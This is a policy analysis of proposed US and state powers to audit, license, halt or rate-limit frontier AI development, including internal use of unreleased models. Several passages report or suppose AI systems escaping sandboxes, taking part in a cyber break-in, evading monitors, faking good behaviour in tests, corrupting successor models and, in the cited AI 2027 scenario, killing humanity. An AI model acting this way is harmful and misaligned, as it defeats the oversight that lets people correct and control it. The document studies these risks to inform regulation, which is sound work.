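A law that gives more examiners access to unreleased models should therefore require them to work in isolated environments, have someone watch each run who can stop it, and report accidents. The incident-reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers, so an outside tester's mistake might go unreported unless the developer heard about it. Isolation has a drawback, because a model may notice that its internet is simulated, but this is less serious than harming a real victim.

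### Auditors by order and by promise

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. If major models continue to appear about every 110 days, companies will release roughly five more between the signing and the first audits. Auditors need the delay to hire and to work out their methods, but the companies and their models may be very different by then.

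The White House wants auditors much sooner. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), is a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for it to recommend how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

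Separately, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained no dates, so on 3 December the SI Force and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
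|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to keep watch on how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for those safeguards into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying |

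The promises are voluntary and have no legal force. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The deadline has at most political force, though that may still be considerable for companies that need the government's goodwill to launch a product.

The promise is also weak. Each company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The minimum standards are not due until a month later, so an auditor who started promptly would have little to check the company against. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators". If that is right, its existing arrangement with METR might already satisfy the accord, even though testing a model is a different job from checking compliance. It is unclear from the published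 commitments whether the auditor must look at models that only the company uses.

How much the deadline achieves will depend more on the terms of the auditors' engagement letters than on the date. A company could give an auditor the right to see records of internal use, choose its own samples and publish its conclusions. But a company could also hire a firm only to read its safety framework and confirm that it has one, and still truthfully report that it had met the deadline.

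### Who pays, and who else could do the work

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it, because the company can decline to renew the contract. A large consulting firm may also hope to sell the company other services. Anthropic's stated criteria address some of this by excluding evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as well as METR.

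METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

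Access is a greater source of dependence, because an evaluator cannot do the work without it and the company decides who gets it. In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and by October it had more access than before. This is encouraging, but it is one company's response to one critical review, and that review still agreed with the company's overall conclusion. A finding that Anthropic should stop using a model would have been a much harder test of the relationship.

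A regulator could reduce both kinds of dependence by choosing the examiner, collecting the fee from the company and guaranteeing access by law. The company would then have no contract to cancel. Government staff would be even more independent of the company, but CAISSI's experience suggests they may be less independent of politicians.

Either way, someone has to find enough examiners. METR's study of faster research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for eleven weeks). Repeating it every quarter at all six companies that signed the accord would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or full-time work for about 14 specialists working 46 weeks each. The study covered only one of the three subjects that METR recommends examining. The other two are whether agents would misbehave and whether they could get away with serious harm. Studying all three at the same depth would take more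 than 40 people, not counting those needed to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

Forty people is not many by the standards of financial auditing, but they would have to understand how companies train frontier models, and the companies are hiring people with that knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another writer had gone to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean an examiner may be inspecting a future employer.

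### Secrets and leaks

Every outside examiner gives people another way to steal a model or learn a company's plans. METR (2026) describes how it tries to limit this risk. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model read its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions. Staff must not put sensitive names in calendar entries, because a screen outside a meeting room might display them. They also must not confirm that METR does not have a particular model, because anyone who heard enough of these denials could work out which models it does have.

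These precautions are sensible, but examiners remain attractive targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and that attackers had later probed its infrastructure systematically. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case. A company can reduce the risk further by keeping the model on its own computers and having the examiner work there, as Anthropic does with its METR team. But an examiner who uses only the company's equipment has to trust the company's logs and may find it harder to keep preliminary findings from the people being examined.

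Secrecy also restricts whom an examiner can warn. METR's policy is that staff should base comments about AI companies on public information and avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. If a researcher saw an unreleased model do something alarming, a confidentiality agreement might stop them from telling anyone outside the project. A law that gave examiners access should therefore let them report an urgent danger straight to a regulator, despite any agreement with the company.

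## Proposed powers to require approval or halt development

An outside examiner can warn a regulator about a dangerous model, but the warning has little effect if the regulator cannot make the company stop. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would give the US government more power to stop companies. Some would require a company to get a licence before taking a certain step, usually releasing a model. Others would let companies go ahead unless an official or a court ordered them to stop. One bill would also allow limits on how quickly a company's models improve.

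Before Congress had passed any of these bills, the government held back two public releases in summer 2026. Neither hold did much to limit the companies' internal use of the models.

### The summer 2026 holds

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary federal testing and said it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two measures together amount to licensing in practice.

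The department used an "is informed" letter, according to the software consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Such a letter lets it require one company to get an export licence without first making a general rule. Export law also treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. An export control could therefore affect staff in Anthropic's American offices.

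The controls lasted 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in the final week. On 30 June, the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactive work on security problems.

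The government published no order in OpenAI's case. On 26 June, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a broad launch. OpenAI did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI was almost certainly aware of what had just happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate.

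The order against Anthropic barred its foreign-national employees, but not their American colleagues, from using the two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that a deemed export could also occur if an internal tool or agent passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Complying could therefore take a lot of work, but it would do little about the main risks of internal use, because an agent run by an American engineer is just as likely to escape its sandbox.

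For 12 days, the government controlled which customers could use GPT-5.6, but this hold did not stop OpenAI from using the model internally. OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype, which led to the Hugging Face break-in, resumed on 7 July, the day before Axios reported the approval.

The holds also had a weak legal basis as AI regulation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the government could not lawfully require preclearance without an existing statutory power or a new law. Export controls are an existing power, but Congress did not design them for deciding whether a model is safe. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks carried by PYMNTS, a business news site. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published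 its testing framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Anthropic said that the June letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to establish a transparent process based on technical facts.

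### Why a ban on deployment misses internal models

A law that bans unapproved "deployment" may have no effect on a model that stays inside the company. Suppose a law requires approval before a company gives outsiders access to a powerful model. A company finishes a model in January, and the regulator refuses approval in March because the model tries to evade its monitors. In April, the company puts 10,000 copies to work training a successor. This complies with the law because no outsider has access. The regulator decides again only when the company wants to release the successor, which the rejected model may have helped to build.

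The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part or hand over materials could not deploy its system outside the company (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

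The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or withholding materials, whether or not the developer deploys anything. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far when they conclude that the bill has no way to enforce its rules on a system used only inside a company. A company that refused throughout a 42-day internal stage like Mythos Preview's would owe at least $42 million. It could argue that its internal model did not meet the bill's requirement of being "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but this would be hard to argue if the model wrote the code for a commercial product.

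The larger gap is that the bill requires developers to take part in testing but not to pass. If the tests found a model extremely dangerous, the department would send the developer a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the model, but the developer could still use it and even release it. The department would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The bill is therefore best understood as a way to gather evidence for a later law.

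Changing the definition of deployment would solve only part of the problem. To control internal use, a law has to require approval for that use, make an exception for testing, and let someone withdraw the approval. It also has to define what counts as stopping. If a company switches off its agents but leaves the weights on an ordinary server, a thief can still take the weights. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype, and an emergency order could require both steps. Inspectors would then have to check computing records to make sure no copies were still running.

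### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

By early December 2026, Congress had three proposals that were more ambitious. Hashim and colleagues compared them in the newsletter *Transformer*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues describe as requiring tests before internal use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also promises civil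 penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Evaluators inside a company could examine checkpoints during training, so they would already have some knowledge of the model when the company asked for approval. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. But an inspector who works beside the same engineers for years may come to share their view of what is normal, so the regulator would have to rotate its staff between companies.

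The final bill should also make clear that the power to block a model covers internal use. If evaluators could test a model before staff used it but the Secretary could stop only its release, the company could still use the model in its research after it failed the test.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Such monitors could see how a company used an internal model, but a licence for release would not control that use. For example, Anthropic could keep using its unreleased Model 2 without applying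 for a licence.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a co-sponsor, set different duties for developers of different sizes. These duties included risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original would also have replaced some state rules with national ones. The revised bill drops that restriction on stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

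A power to block is harder to use without a standard. Suppose a verifier reports that a model evades its monitor in 3% of trials. If a standard allowed at most 1%, the regulator would have a clear reason to act. Otherwise, it would have to argue in each case that the rate was too high, probably against a company with more experts. A fixed limit can be wrong or go out of date, so the regulator would need to be able to revise it.

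| Proposal | What needs approval or can be stopped | Who tests | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release by a developer that refuses to take part | Department of Energy, with outside assessors where feasible | Taking part, with no required result |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, with tests before internal use as well | Government evaluators inside companies | Set by the government |
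| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent organisations | Approval needed for each advanced model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | A model the government considers dangerous | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use that poses an imminent, very large risk | Evaluators who certify themselves | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

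The Commerce Department would make the decision to block under SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Under Anthropic's draft, it would have to persuade a court.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

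All these federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more favourable, as Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump could veto them. Having a Republican sponsor therefore helps the SAFE AI Act, but it would need much more Republican support.

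### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government stop a model's "release or use", which could plausibly include internal use. But the government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

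Nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI disclosed in 2026 clearly met that threshold. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack by models that had escaped their test environment, but its known damage was far below $1 billion. The reported way around Fable's safeguards would not have met the threshold either, because Anthropic found that it exposed only minor, already known software flaws. Supporters of the threshold can reply that it concerns future risk, so officials could use a smaller incident as evidence of a larger danger. Officials would still have to show that the danger was imminent, which is hard when nobody knows how to measure whether a model will try to undermine human control.

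The draft relies on outside evaluators for warnings. They would register with the Commerce Department, examine companies periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A ban on result-based payments would not prevent this, because a company could still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time.

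The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Adding a sentence that requires this could correct the imbalance.

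A court's involvement would protect companies from orders like the one Anthropic received in June, which came without a detailed explanation. It could also be too slow. If the court took 30 days to decide, Anthropic's draft would let the company use the model in the meantime, leaving the public to bear the risk of the delay. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, the government could block a release before the company went to court, so a mistaken decision could harm the company.

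A law could avoid the main drawbacks of both approaches by letting an official stop a model immediately, but for only two weeks unless a court extended the order. The Center for American Progress recommends a similar temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. For an internal model, the court hearing would have to be partly secret because the evidence might describe how to misuse the model or defeat its safeguards.

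Anthropic's draft would also override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim acknowledges that it handles security, containment failures and automated research better than the original FRONTIER Act. But with state laws overridden and federal standards ruled out, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism. The company's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough".

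### California's proposal to halt training

The ASSURE Act, a California bill from December 2026, would put independent safety auditors inside companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill reportedly also provides for emergency halts to training, which would go further than a power to stop a release.

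An order to halt training could be useful when a model becomes dangerous before anyone has used it for ordinary work. For example, an auditor might learn that a checkpoint has escaped its sandbox and that the company plans to resume training the next morning. A ban on release would not help, and a rule on internal use might not yet apply. An order to stop training would give the company time to repair the sandbox and find out what the model did.

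An order to halt training would delay the company but need not destroy its work, because engineers can resume from a saved checkpoint. Halting a whole training cluster could interrupt work on other models, so the order should specify which runs must stop. It should also state the conditions for resuming, such as an isolated test environment and a successful attempt to reproduce and fix the fault. Without these conditions, officials might keep renewing the order because nobody wants responsibility for ending it.

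An auditor inside the company would notice more than an official who received quarterly reports. But the auditor should not be the only person who can order a halt, since the company could pressure the auditor, or the auditor could make a mistake. The auditor could instead send the evidence to a state office that had to decide within a day or two whether to order a halt.

### Limits on how quickly models improve

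The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used in development. CAISI could require a certain level of "meaningful human oversight" too. Hashim and colleagues think this would, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on growth would address a problem that tests of individual models can miss. Each model might pass its test, but new models could arrive too quickly for people to understand one before it helps build the next. Suppose a company's effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, but a regulator allowed it to double at most once every six months. The same growth would take about 19 months (log 9 / log 2 ≈ 3.17 periods of six months), which would give safety researchers about seven more months to work.

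Limiting computing power is simpler than limiting capability, because an inspector can count chips and operations. But the limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms made computation three times as productive each year, a company's effective compute would triple annually even if it used no more computation for training. If automated research raised the yearly gain to a factor of nine, as in the scenario by Stix and colleagues, the limit would fail when it was most needed. This is a good reason to combine the limit with a rule on human oversight.

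A direct limit on capability needs a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits on 30 November, in a call for standards to keep people in control of AI. AI companies would agree on how far models may exceed human ability and would revise these limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

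Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the passage, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

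Perplexity is a practical measure for regulating internal models because testers can calculate it from a checkpoint in the middle of pretraining, before the model can use tools or follow instructions. A company could learn that it was approaching a limit months before staff could use the model. The test is also inexpensive, produces a single number and doesn't require testers to give the model dangerous tasks.

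Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published its perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is convincing because perplexity, like effective compute, misses much of the gain from later training, tools and longer reasoning. A company might also game the measure by making its model less confident. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 each time, for a perplexity of about 1.1. If engineers lowered that probability to 0.5, the perplexity would rise to 2. The correct token would still be the model's first choice, so the model would be about as useful but would appear much weaker.

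Inspectors could prevent that trick by testing the original weights. The third problem would be harder to prevent, because a company that had reached its limit on pretraining would have a strong reason to improve its model in other ways, such as reinforcement learning. Models have learned some of their worst behaviour in reinforcement learning, including ways of getting round restrictions to finish a task, so a limit on perplexity alone could encourage a riskier kind of training.

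Perplexity could still give an early warning, with other tests used to decide whether a company may continue. Those tests would have to include long practical tasks and AI research, and testers would have to let the model use its best tools. OpenAI's plan also depends on agreement between companies, and a company that expected a rival to break the agreement would have a reason to break it first. The SAFE AI Act could bind every company subject to American law, but not developers elsewhere.

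### What approval would cost

The shortage of experts is the most immediate practical difficulty. Khan complained that the government began holding back models without doing any preparatory work or hiring any of the experts it needed. A licensing office without enough staff would either delay companies or approve models it had barely examined.

The number of reviews depends on what needs approval. If each of the six companies that signed the September accord released a major model every 110 days, the office would receive about 20 applications a year. At three weeks each, these would take 60 team-weeks, which two teams could manage. If each company also needed a three-week review for one important change to an internal model every month, the office would have 72 more reviews a year. These would take another 216 team-weeks and require almost five more teams. Independent verifiers could do some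 of this work, but the government would still need staff who could recognize a poor review. Limiting approval to large increases in capability or access would also reduce the office's work.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have a different objection. It would be almost impossible for them to meet a standard that relied on filters or customer monitoring, because users can remove a model's safeguards and developers cannot withdraw the model once people have copies. These facts also make testing before release more important, because developers may be unable to correct problems found later.

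A badly drafted law could also affect people who never trained a frontier model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act covers anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. A start-up that adapted a large open-weight model might have to join the federal programme and face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. The original FRONTIER Act avoided much of this by matching duties to a developer's size. A duty to get approval for internal use could similarly apply only to companies that train the largest models or use them to automate AI research.

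RANE warns that restrictions on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win, both in building models and in selling them abroad. A release rule could at least apply to foreign models offered in the United States, but American inspectors have no comparable way to control how a Chinese company uses a model internally.

The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. A three-week test is unlikely to make a company lose its lead, especially if evaluators do much of the work during training. The illustrative growth limit would set a company back much further, because it would add seven months to progress that would otherwise take a year. A government that adopted it would need either an agreement with other countries or good reason to think that the danger was worse than falling behind. Weak controls also carry competitive risks, since a foreign rival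 that stole the weights of an American model would gain the model's abilities without paying to develop them.

Some also worry that officials would abuse the power to approve models. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including control over what models are allowed to say. The Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, fears that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and a quick appeal would make such abuse harder. These safeguards matter even more for internal models, because customers would not notice if officials blocked one.

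Finally, a law may take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would increase 27-fold in that time (9^1.5 = 27). The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and rushed standards could do damage. But in the meantime, the Secretary would have an emergency power without the evaluators who would normally show when to use it. Congress could narrow this gap by requiring companies, as soon as the law passed, to tell the Commerce Department before putting a much stronger model to work and to keep records of what its agents do, since neither requirement would need a finished safety standard.

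## Whether delaying public release widens the gap with internal models

Most of the approval powers before Congress would let officials hold back a model's release while the company's own staff kept using it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, warns in *Beware delaying public deployment* (mid-2026) that such delays may do more harm than good. The post tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless development and internal use slow down too. Otherwise, the delay could widen the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best publicly available one.

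### The AI Futures Project's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A company puts a model to work on AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor.
2. If a misaligned model does this research, its successor will probably be misaligned too. A model that serves only a few people could likewise pass on its loyalties.
3. Once a successor is capable enough to take over, people will struggle to keep it from the public. It might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape. Competition might also push the company to release it, or thieves might steal it.
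4. People therefore need to intervene before a misaligned model takes charge of the research.
5. A delay that affects only release leaves the research running. Meanwhile, the public, policymakers and outside researchers know less about what AI can do and have weaker tools for responding.

In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by that December, so a safety test in 2030, when one of its descendants kills off humanity, would come years too late.

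Kwon and Casper agree that internal use is "upstream" of public release, because it determines which models later reach the public and when. The claim that a misaligned model would pass on its goals is much less certain. Nobody has reported a model sabotaging its successor outside a simulation, and people still set research priorities. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model was well below the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends. The argument therefore applies mainly to future models that do most of the research.

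If a misaligned model could corrupt its successor, that would be a reason to control internal use, but it would not show that delaying release does harm. The AI Futures post bases its case against delay on the claim that outsiders lose a great deal when they can't use the newest model. It argues that access for selected partners is a poor substitute, because a full release reveals more about a model's abilities and makes far more people aware of them. This may underrate selected access, since METR learned a lot from a few people working inside Anthropic. But a few examiners cannot prepare the public for a new model or put it to use in thousands of organisations.

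The post also acknowledges that a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release. Holding back a dangerous model therefore has some value even while internal work continues. The post's concern that legal liability would delay releases without affecting internal use rests on the assumption that internal use does no direct harm. Weeks later, OpenAI's unreleased prototype undermined that assumption by taking part in the Hugging Face break-in.

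### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by g points a month on a capability index, and the public gets each model d months after staff do. The gap between the best internal and public models is then g × d points.

If a new rule adds a test of T months between first internal use and release, the gap grows to g × (d + T). If the test comes before internal use instead, staff and the public both get the model T months later. The public is still d months behind the staff, so the gap stays at g × d.

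The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can supply a value for g. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, reports that the company's models gained 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5. After Opus 4.6 the rate was 67.4 points a year, but that figure depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. The table uses both rates, with a release lag of 1.5 months and a one-month test.

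| Policy | Lag | Gap at 15.5 points a year | Gap at 67.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new test | 1.5 months | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| New test delays release only | 2.5 months | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| New test delays internal use and release equally | 1.5 months | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| Company moves a month of existing tests ahead of internal use and keeps its launch date | 0.5 months | 0.6 | 2.8 |

At the faster rate, a one-month test that delayed only public release would widen the gap between internal and public models by 5.6 points. That is about two-thirds of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which scored roughly 8 points lower.

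Running existing tests earlier looks like the best option for limiting the gap, because the public waits no longer than before and staff get a shorter head start. But a company cannot move all its tests, because some need finished safeguards or long sessions of real work.

Delaying internal use also leaves a finished model on the company's servers. Unless the company pauses development during the delay, the gap between the models it has and those the public can use still grows, and thieves have more to steal.

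### What the model leaves out

In practice, capabilities jump with each new model. If a company finished a model every 110 days and released it 42 days after staff got access, the public would be a full generation behind 38% of the time and level with staff the rest of the time. The average gap would still be g × d, but outsiders would see sudden changes. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an online discussion, adds that if companies keep the same release schedule while progress speeds up, outsiders will see larger jumps, even if progress looks smooth from inside.

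If AI progress accelerates, a fixed delay in public release can leave outsiders further behind. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post about outside safety researchers, includes a guess that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. It uses projections from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which the best internal model in June 2028 speeds up software research by a factor of 2.8, and one three months older by a factor of about 2. By February 2029, the projected factors are 84 and 9. With a three-month lag, outsiders would miss a little under a third of the speed-up in June 2028 and almost 90% of it in February 2029. The projections are highly speculative, and according to the post they probably overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work gains less from AI than software research does.

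A delay can also slow progress. Staff would keep working with the old model while they waited for the new one, so if the new model made research 20% faster, a month without it would mean losing about six days of progress at the old pace. The loss would be much larger for a model that could do most of the research alone, which is also when the AI Futures argument for slowing internal use is strongest.

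Finally, a single index hides differences between subjects. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers pass those requests to Opus 4.8. A release can therefore close the gap in ordinary office work while leaving a large gap in cybersecurity.

### What is known about the real gap

No outsider has a consistent record of how the gap has changed. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, gives some of the dates. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the abilities of o1, an early reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition then pushed companies to release models sooner. Shlegeris guesses that working inside an AI company is now about as informative as seeing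 2.5 months into the future. That estimate includes other inside knowledge, such as how the company trains its models, so it is only loosely related to the capability gap.

Shlegeris expects the gap to widen again if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models. Anthropic's Model 2 may be an early example. Anthropic does not plan to release it, and Axios reported that the company is not slowing development broadly. The AI Futures post warns about this combination.

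Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did not bother to give an internal research model a full set of general skills, so Model 2's small lead over Mythos 5 on the company's general index may understate the gap. On the test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview, which staff had been using since February, scored 54.8%. That was behind Model 2 but ahead of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the public Fable 5. By this measure, the model that Anthropic launched in June was worse at research than the one its staff already had, so launching a newer model did not close the gap.

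In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear prediction expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while 20% expected companies to release them publicly. One participant suggested that companies would keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them.

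Companies, however, have a financial reason not to delay release. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7x in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in 2026. A company that stopped selling its best models would risk much of that growth. The evidence suggests that the lag before public release shortened up to 2025 and may have begun to lengthen in 2026, but most of the recent evidence comes from one company.

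### The case for waiting

Releasing a model makes it available to people who want to do harm, and the AI Futures post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The post is unsure about the next one to five years and thinks delay is likely to be harmful after that, because society would have had less practice with powerful AI. It considered the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos Preview's level quite low. Anthropic was more worried about Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if the model had no safeguards.

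A delay can also give defenders a head start. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview for fear of speeding up cyberattacks. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

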